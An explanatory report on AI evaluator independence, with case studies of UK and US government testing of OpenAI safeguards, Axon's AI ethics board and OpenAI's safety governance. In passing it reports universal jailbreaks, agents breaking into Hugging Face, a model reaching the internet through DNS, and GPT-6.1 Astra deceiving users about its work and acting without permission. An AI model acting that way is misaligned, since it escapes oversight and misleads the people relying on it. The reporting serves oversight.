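# Bodies that both assess and shape an AI system: review boards, evaluators and incident investigations

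## What it means to assess an AI system and to shape it

Companies that build advanced AI systems are rarely the only ones to judge whether those systems are safe. Government institutes, nonprofits, consultancies and review boards test the systems, examine their safeguards and report what they find. Many of these bodies also help change what they assess by suggesting fixes, advising on tests, approving releases or helping to write the rules that later releases must meet. Doing both can make a body more useful, but it can make its findings harder to trust.

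For example, in May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI had built to stop people using its models for biological harm. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated rounds in which the institute probed a prototype and OpenAI strengthened it. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute's staff worked directly with OpenAI's engineers on particular problems. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, the way it enforced its policies and the training of its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content. In September OpenAI published the institute's view that the safeguards, which the institute had helped to improve, had become substantially stronger.

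They may well have been right, but a reader cannot know how a tester who had no part in shaping the safeguards would have judged them. The UK AI Security Institute says openly that it has two purposes, informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers make their systems more secure.

Sometimes nobody outside the company checks the repair. In spring 2026 the institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that defeats safeguards across a range of forbidden requests, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. When two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring that October, they had not verified its patches either, according to The Straits Times'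 *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

In this report, a developer is the company that builds the AI system, and an evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that assesses its systems or practices. Assessment means finding out and reporting how an AI system or its safeguards behave. Influence is any effect a body has on how the developer builds, trains, tests, protects or releases the system. A body is independent when it can reach and state a finding without fear of retaliation or hope of reward from the developer.

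The international code of ethics for accountants (IESBA, 2024) distinguishes independence of mind, which means that nothing improper sways a conclusion, from independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable and well-informed outsider would see no reason to doubt that. Because outsiders can inspect only the appearance, much of the argument about AI evaluators concerns contracts, offices and payments, even where nobody alleges a dishonest finding.

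### Degrees of influence

A useful way to order the degrees of influence is by how much of its own work a body will find when it reassesses the system.

The lowest degree of shaping is informing, in which the evaluator reports a finding and the developer decides what to do about it. The effect can still be quick. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the British institute's American counterpart, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI combined them with another kind of attack to produce a takeover that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's findings had changed the product, but OpenAI made the repair itself, so CAISI could have retested it without assessing its own work.

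An evaluator who makes recommendations goes on record about what the developer should do. While preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible so that it could estimate the worst case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and recommending improvements, some of which changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded the recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. Such a record shows which parts of the method the assessors would be defending if it were questioned later.

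A model may also have to pass a release gate, where a named person or body must approve it before anyone uses or releases it. Whoever approves the model is partly responsible for the decision. If the model later does harm, anyone who honestly reviews the release will also have to review the approval.

A body that designs a fix becomes tied to the safeguard itself. The British institute came close to this in its work with OpenAI's engineers, though OpenAI's account does not separate what each side contributed. Writing the rules goes further, because the body then sets the standard used to judge systems. It can apply that standard faithfully and still miss whatever the standard leaves out. CAISI tests systems and prompts repairs, and it also works with the British institute on measurement practices and standards for AI, according to NIST, the US standards agency it belongs to.

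This order is not a ranking by power, because a body that writes rules nobody enforces may have less influence over a release than one official who can block it.

### Why one body ends up doing both

Governments have combined assessing and shaping since they began testing these models. When the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, NIST announced that the institute planned to test both companies' models and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

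One reason is that few people can do the work. In NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies already. A developer that needs to fix a fault will also naturally turn to whoever understood the system well enough to find it.

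The need for access also pushes assessors towards shaping the system. For the British institute's tests, OpenAI supplied models without their usual refusals, gave access to the reasoning of its internal monitors and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. It also built special configurations in response to the institute's results. Testing at that depth needs steady cooperation from the developer's engineers, and a tester who can see how the system works will often see how to fix a fault as well. In the gpt-oss case, the experiments needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the large laboratories have, so the practical option was to review OpenAI's own work.

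Evaluators also want their findings to matter. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before the decision to release. An evaluator who stays out of that cycle and publishes afterwards may remain independent without influencing the system.

Assessing an AI system and shaping it can each interfere with the other. A body that helped choose a safeguard has a reason to find that it works. The opposite problem gets less attention: engineers who expect an adviser's notes to end up in a public report have a reason to show the adviser less. IESBA defends confidentiality for accountants on similar grounds, arguing that clients share information more freely when they know it will go no further. But an AI evaluator who promises confidentiality in return for candour withholds information from the public, whom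 the assessment was supposed to inform.

### Five threats to independence

IESBA identifies five types of threat to an accountant's judgement, and all of them have counterparts in AI evaluation. A threat is a circumstance that could distort someone's judgement, whether or not it has done so.

The most familiar problem is self-interest, where a financial or other interest improperly influences the result. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and the free computing power it receives give it an incentive to keep relations with AI companies "cordial". It says it takes no other payment from the companies or their employees. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline it. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the result, which rules out the crudest kind of bribe but doesn't remove an assessor's ordinary wish to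 be invited back.

The self-review threat arises when people judge work that they designed, advised on or approved. The British institute's verdict on safeguards it had helped strengthen is a clear example. IESBA also counts work done by anyone else in the same firm, so having a colleague run the retest does not remove the threat.

A long or close relationship between an evaluator and a company creates a familiarity threat, because the evaluator may become too sympathetic to the company or too accepting of its work. METR disclosed in one report that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosted AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. The field is so small that a flat ban on such ties might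 leave nobody able to do the job.

Advocacy means promoting a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, one who works inside the developer with access much like an employee's. Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's tools to businesses through a joint business group the two companies announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A firm that recommends a product to its customers has taken a public position on that product. The sales work also earns Accenture money, which creates a self-interest threat. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against embedded evaluators having other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

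Intimidation covers real or perceived pressure that deters someone from acting objectively. IESBA gives the example of an accountant who faces dismissal over a disagreement. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent is losing access to the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but received four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. An evaluator may worry that protesting a short window will mean less time with the next model, even if the short window is not itself a threat.

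IESBA gives accountants three ways to deal with a threat too serious to accept: remove the circumstance that causes it, apply a safeguard that reduces it, or turn down the work. Some people in AI favour removal. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of 22 experts regarded it as obvious that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit that developer.

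### How feedback uses up a test

Helping with a repair would damage an evaluator's measurements even if the evaluator had no stake in the repair and no friends at the company. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A body writes 200 scenarios in which a model might misbehave, tests the model on them, and counts 20 failures. It gives the scenarios to the developer, which trains the model on them. The body then reruns those 200, along with 200 held-out scenarios of the same kind that the developer has never seen.

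| Test | Failures | Rate | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 200, before training | 20 | 10% | How often the original model fails in situations of this kind |
| Same 200, after training | 2 | 1% | How well the training repaired the cases the developer had seen |
| Held-out 200, after training | 14 | 7% | How often the retrained model fails in situations of this kind |

The model's failure rate fell by 90% on familiar scenarios but by only 30% on new ones, to 7%. Both results are accurate, but the 7% is the relevant figure for deciding whether to release the model, because users will bring it new situations.

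Even the 30% improvement is uncertain. If both sets of scenarios are random draws from the same pool, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 percentage points worse to 8.5 points better, so the retrained model might be no safer in general than the old one. The gap between 2 failures and 14 is too large to attribute to chance. The body therefore has good evidence that its old test has stopped measuring general behaviour, but poor evidence that the model improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 10% to 7%, it would need roughly 1,350 scenarios in each set. Running the original model on the held-out scenarios as well would make the comparison more precise and take less work.

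Feedback makes a test less reliable the next time it is used, because every detail that helps the developer repair a failure also reveals what is in the test. A developer can tune a system to the test most obviously by training on those details, but also by building several versions and keeping the one that scores best on the old scenarios. Once the body explains in detail the 14 new failures on the held-out scenarios, it needs another set, and writing one takes expertise and time that evaluators already lack.

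Something similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI improved its monitors against the universal jailbreaks that the British institute had found and measured them against the same set. A better score on that set would be like the drop from 20 failures to 2. The institute's new attacks late in the summer are stronger evidence of improvement. By then, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warning flags.

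Results about a model also go out of date without any feedback. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that assurance about models goes out of date faster than assurance about the surrounding systems or company governance, because attack methods and the models themselves keep changing. A held-out scenario helps only if the model does not recognise it as a test. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to observe how the models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

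### The three lines model

Large companies, especially banks, have a standard way of dividing these jobs among their own staff, called the three lines model. The first line is the people who run the business and the controls on its risks. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) identifies these people in an AI company as the research leads and product managers. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, reissued the model in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* call for safeguards whenever the head of internal audit also takes on second-line duties. In these terms, an outside evaluator does second-line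 work when recommending a fix and third-line work when later vouching for the result.

In a 2015 survey, 75% of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no good studies of whether it reduces risk. Critics often complain that the second line sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Auditors seem comfortable with some mixing of roles. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no danger to internal audit's independence in any of the responsibilities it shares with the second line, though they were judging the kind of arrangements they work in.

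### Independence and power

Internal audit also shows that independence and power are different. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) explains that, under the 2026 model, internal audit offers both assurance and advice but makes no decisions for management. Internal audit can tell the board that a control has failed, but it cannot stop a product. A safety regulator that is funded by the legislature and can refuse a licence has both independence and a veto.

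Lacking power over a system does not make a body independent. Under contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, outside assessors had no say over a release and needed the company's written approval before publishing their findings. The terms also counted the assessors' own work product as confidential. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

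Someone who is not independent can also hold a veto. For example, a company might require its head of safety to approve every release, while letting the chief executive dismiss that person at will. The head of safety would then have more power over the model than any outside evaluator, but also more to lose by using that power.

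## Axon's AI Ethics Board, 2018 to 2022

Axon Enterprise, which changed its name from Taser in 2017, sells stun weapons, body cameras and evidence-storage software to police forces. In April 2018 it set up an AI Ethics Board of outside experts to advise on the AI products it was considering. The board could not approve or block anything, but for four years it saw products before the public did and persuaded Axon to change course on some of them. In June 2022, nine of its twelve members resigned over a plan for drones armed with Tasers. The members published accounts of how they worked and why they left, so outsiders can follow this case more closely than most.

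### Appointment, pay and access

Axon named eight members on the day of the board's first meeting. They included a police chief, a sheriff, a law professor and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher then at Oxford who later worked for OpenAI. Axon chose these members itself, after consulting some of them. According to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the early members then suggested others and the existing board ratified them, which brought the total to eleven by June 2019.

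Axon had also invited civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most of them declined. In the month of the board's first meeting, 42 organisations wrote to it asking it to treat live face recognition on body cameras as unethical whatever the safeguards. They also asked it to review all of Axon's digital products, including those without AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed the letter. Its surveillance litigation director, Jennifer Lynch, later joined the board and was among the nine members who resigned.

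Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, up to $15,000 in all, and covered travel. Some members refused the meeting fee or gave it to charity. Axon also gave $20,000 to the Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University's law school, towards staffing the board and preparing its report. The centre's director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board and later chaired it. The sums were modest, but Axon was paying both the advisers and the people who drafted their agendas. Members may have valued the fees less than the access, which let them see what a leading police supplier was planning.

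The board's charter was a set of operating principles written as promises from Axon. The company agreed to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and to explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and how people might misuse them. Employees with concerns could go to a board member who acted as ombudsperson. After its first year, the board reported that Axon had supplied all the information the board had requested.

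In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements covering products in development. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but if Axon abandoned it before then, even on the board's advice, they had to keep what they knew confidential. In practice, Axon agreed whenever members asked to tell journalists something that the agreements might have covered.

### Advice before launch

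Meetings usually took two days, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, and his product staff regularly joined the discussion. At first Axon's presentations took up much of the time, and in one case members learned that a product was being developed only shortly before they were due to discuss it. Axon responded by scheduling meetings around product development and sending briefings in advance, often as short videos.

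The board wanted to see ideas before Axon began designing them, because later changes could cost too much. It considered one proposed use of a product at a time, asking first what problem the use would solve, then what harm it might do, and finally what design would help. A proposal could fail at the first question. The board had neither the time nor the expertise to review everything Axon sold this way, and it gave only brief attention to a new Taser and a new body camera.

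The board spent more of its first year on face recognition than on any other technology. Members and Axon staff worked through three hypothetical uses on body cameras: identifying drivers who had forgotten their licences, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local most-wanted list. All three were more complicated than they first looked. For instance, nobody knew how often police had to take drivers to the station just to identify them, so the board could not tell how much the first use would help.

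In June 2019 the board advised that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more errors with women, young people and people of colour. The board would not reconsider until accuracy was far better and equal across groups, and it did not decide whether this use could ever be ethical. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching for its cameras or its evidence-storage software. Face matching identifies a person by comparing their face with those in a database.

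Smith's answer was narrower than the request. In a statement quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*, he said that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time". The Policing Project's later summary, *Axon AI Ethics Board*, describes a wider agreement not to develop face matching products given the state of the technology at the time. Axon had told the board that none of its staff were then building face matching into a product, so the promise required little immediate change. It did mean that the largest American maker of body cameras had publicly turned down a feature that other companies were hurrying to deploy.

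Axon could also use the board's advice to market its products. In October 2019 it announced a licence plate reader on the same day that the board published a report on such devices, calling for regulation of the whole industry. Axon presented its reader as the industry's first AI-powered system built on an ethical design, said that the reader followed the board's guidelines, and quoted Friedman in the press release. One of the recommendations it cited was that nobody should sell the data commercially, but Axon said this was already its practice. Customers could not easily tell which safeguards existed because of the board.

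In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members nevertheless credited their influence with the decision on face recognition and with Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting social media data. They also acknowledged that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice.

### The Taser drone

*Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the dispute, from the perspective of the nine board members who resigned. In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on drones or robots and fire remotely. The board considered the plan for more than a year, and Axon agreed that the board could publish a full report on its decision.

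The board considered only the use of Taser drones that its members found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police facing an armed person often use a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser close enough while the officer stayed back, and the person might survive. The board designed a pilot programme around that case before deciding whether to support it. A human would have to decide on every shot, and a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon first. Police would need permission from elected legislators and would have to publish video of each incident. Axon could disable a customer's drones if the customer misused them.

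In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the pilot, even assuming Axon adopted every safeguard. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year, and they thought the safeguards strong enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that police forces would obey the rules. The United States has some 18,000 forces, of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another. It was also unclear whether Tasers reduce shootings. A literature review funded by Axon found only three studies capable of showing cause and effect, and their results were mixed. In the Chicago study, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers received Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns.

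Two-thirds of the board voted against a pilot that the board itself had designed, despite the threat of self-review. One reason may be that the members had never treated the design as an endorsement. They knew Axon might go ahead regardless and wanted strict controls in place if it did.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon soon told the board that it was about to announce a Taser drone for stopping mass shootings. Members objected strongly. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Friedman said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. On 2 June Axon (2022) announced that it had formally begun development, as part of a long-term plan to detect and stop mass shootings in less than 60 seconds. Executives described drones stored in school ceilings, with remote operators guided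 by the schools' cameras.

This plan was much wider than the pilot. The board had discussed school shootings only briefly and had never proposed safeguards for them. It had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. The board had voted less than three weeks earlier and had not yet had a chance to explain its reasons to the company.

Nine members announced their resignations on 6 June, and the Policing Project gave up its staffing role. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) says the board had 13 members, but the former members say it had 12, which fits the eight-to-four vote. Axon paused the project. Friedman and his co-authors describe this as a response to the resignations, although they date Axon's statement to 5 June, the day before the members published their own. Axon probably knew of the resignations before the public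 did.

Smith defended the announcement in an Associated Press interview cited in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), saying that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He rejected the charge that Axon was exploiting the shootings. After the resignations, he regretted that members had left before Axon could hear and answer their technical questions. Friedman replied, in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product and had no need to rush.

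Smith had a point about public debate, because a board bound to secrecy is a poor substitute for it, and announcing the drone freed the members to publish their objections. But he could have waited a few weeks for the report that Axon had already agreed to. Axon later told shareholders it estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. Even if the figure is right, it supports only the narrow use that the board had studied, not the use of drones in schools.

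### What a different design might have changed

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the task into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. Axon's board was weakest on legal structure and binding decisions. It was not a separate legal entity, and Axon could replace it at will. Meta, by contrast, funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust and has agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual disputed posts on Facebook and Instagram.

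A binding vote would have stopped the pilot in May 2022, but it might not have stopped the announcement in June, because Axon had never put the school plan to a vote. To stop the announcement, the board would have needed a rule that Axon could not announce a risky product until the board had finished reviewing it. Axon had promised only to discuss such products before launch, with no minimum period and no penalty for breaking the promise.

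A veto could also have deprived the board of its early view of products. Axon showed members ideas that it had barely begun to work on, and it might have withheld those ideas from people who could block them. Companies that want a binding check have tended to keep it within the company, as OpenAI later did by giving a committee of its own directors power over releases. A more modest option for Axon was to keep the board advisory but require the company to publish its reasons before acting against a vote.

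The members' strongest means of pressure was to resign. Their vote did not stop Axon from announcing a larger project, but their resignations, amid wide public criticism, helped bring about a pause. However, they could resign only once, and afterward they could no longer observe what Axon did from within the board.

A dispute over membership can end a board before it gives any advice. On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders, to advise on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Axon's board had also faced protests about its membership at the start, but it continued and gave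 its members a say in choosing new ones.

### Axon's arrangements since 2022

In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which replaced the ethics board and a separate community panel. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup reported that one of the company's executive vice presidents led it. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists American and British academics and community leaders as members, and says they review a limited number of early-stage products each year. In September 2023 The Markup found no public reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon has since made a year-end report for 2023 available.

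Axon did not give up on armed drones. In July 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September it told The Markup that the Taser drone was still in early research and that it had none for sale.

Axon has also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a limited trial of it on Axon body cameras (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). Smith called the trial early-stage field research rather than a product launch. Friedman objected, in an Associated Press report carried by the Daily Herald, that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, the cameras checked faces against a watch list of "high-risk offenders", and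 trained officers reviewed possible matches. The watch list resembles the most-wanted list the ethics board considered in 2019. The board had expected to revisit face recognition as the technology improved, but it disbanded more than three years before the trial began.

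## OpenAI's internal safety group and its board committee

OpenAI keeps its main safety checks inside its own organisation, whereas Axon's ethics board consisted of outsiders who could advise the company but not stop it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its managers, reviews the most capable models and recommends what to do about them, but cannot block a release. The Safety and Security Committee sits above the group and can block a release. Its members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

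### From first tests to release

OpenAI's written procedure, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, mostly written in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI was still using the Critical rating in November, when it released a specialised hacking model, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

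| Step | Who acts | What they can do | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the danger | OpenAI staff; the Safety Advisory Group approves their threat models | Set the thresholds | Shapes |
| Testing the model | OpenAI staff, sometimes with outside testers | Measure capabilities and report them to the group | Assesses |
| Judging capability | Safety Advisory Group | Find that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, ask for deeper tests, recommend safeguards | Both |
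| Building safeguards | OpenAI staff | Choose, build and test safeguards, and report on them to the group | Both |
| Judging safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards | Both |
| Deciding | The chief executive or a delegate | Accept or reject the advice, and accept any remaining risk | Shapes |
| Overseeing | Safety and Security Committee, and the full board | Demand reports, review decisions, reverse them | Both |

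GPT-6 Astra was a difficult test of this procedure. On 7 August 2026, after early tests suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused internal work on it until it could meet stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new standard, but much of the work was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

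OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity. It also planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists OpenAI's own tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) alongside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research. OpenAI released the model that week, less than four weeks after the first warning.

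The 2025 framework contained no safeguards for a Critical model. It only required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified some, and OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. In mid-August, when Astra was already suspected of being Critical, the company was still planning the revision. It therefore had to decide what a Critical model required while preparing Astra for release, which gave it a strong reason to choose requirements that Astra could meet. This is a clear case of self-review, though it doesn't show that the safeguards were weak.

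### A group that advises the people who appoint it

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The group is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

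Although the group lacks formal power, it helps shape almost everything it reviews. It approves the threat models, recommends safeguards, and then judges whether they are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, it can also propose changes to the rules. This creates a threat of self-review at several points.

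Outsiders would struggle to tell whether leadership had overruled the group. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can, within limits, ask for a summary of its recommendations. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing the model, but it does not promise to publish the group's recommendation.

### The committee and the attorneys general

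OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman, its chief executive, as a member. In September 2024 it re-formed the committee without him and with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them, but he was back within days and most of those directors soon left.

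In 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the control of the foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged the plan but let it proceed on conditions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, the terms require safety and security decisions to rest only on OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. The foundation oversees those decisions through the committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

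Axon could ignore its board without breaking any promise to a public authority. OpenAI would find that harder, because two states have a record of what it agreed to. California has also shown that it will go to court. In November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents involving its models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta counted 80 incidents and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

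The committee still has a financial tie to the company it oversees. After the restructuring, the foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI Group, so delaying a profitable model could reduce the value of the foundation's main asset. The mission-only condition requires directors to disregard that financial interest but cannot remove it.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models and had on many other occasions asked for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain treats this as limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job, which seems fair. A request is weaker than an order, but OpenAI had good reason to take the committee's requests seriously because the committee could halt a release anyway.

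It is less clear how the committee's review fits into the procedure. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Kolter's mention of a final review also suggests that it reviews important models before release. In the 2025 framework, however, the chief executive decides and the board may reverse the decision. If that still holds, a release can go ahead unless the directors object. If the committee's approval were required, it could wait until it was satisfied, but to object it must understand the problem before the release date, which comes quickly at OpenAI.

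### Who stopped what in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI responded by pausing research in which its models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it gave the break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating as its two reasons for slowing down. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller runs produced more evidence about the models' behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

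The next pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The model used DNS, the internet's address system, to contact an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second AI model, which monitors training, detected this activity. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October.

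OpenAI announced both pauses in the company's name, and it isn't publicly known which body ordered either one. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, briefed reporters in August, which suggests that research leaders were closely involved. Сизов notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when Christiano joined the board in September. The committee may have demanded the August pause or only heard about it afterwards.

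Both incidents also happened before anyone had decided whether to release the models involved. A committee whose best-known power is to halt releases could have done its job perfectly without preventing them.

Staff and software now have some of the power to stop work. Under the August rules, when the monitoring system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

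*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI added in November. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor cancels a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all the models it covers stop. None of this depends on the researchers running the experiment, so they cannot keep a job running by leaving a safety check out of their code.

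### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. It said the cancellation was separate from the training pause, which involved other models.

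OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, so the assessment clearly affected the outcome. Jain and Altman both defended the final decision in public, but that doesn't establish who made it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or the board committee asked for it. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

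If Altman was right, the episode was an easy test of OpenAI's procedure. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI already had a new model on sale. The test would be harder if safety staff distrusted a model that customers badly wanted.

On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had departed from safety rules more often in tests than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to an AFP report in Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*. OpenAI had released Astra and then withheld its successor for getting worse. The institute and OpenAI used different tests, so their results don't prove that OpenAI applied its standard inconsistently. But OpenAI has not published a limit on how much deception or overreach it accepts, so outsiders cannot check whether it was consistent.

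### Safety cases and earlier reviews

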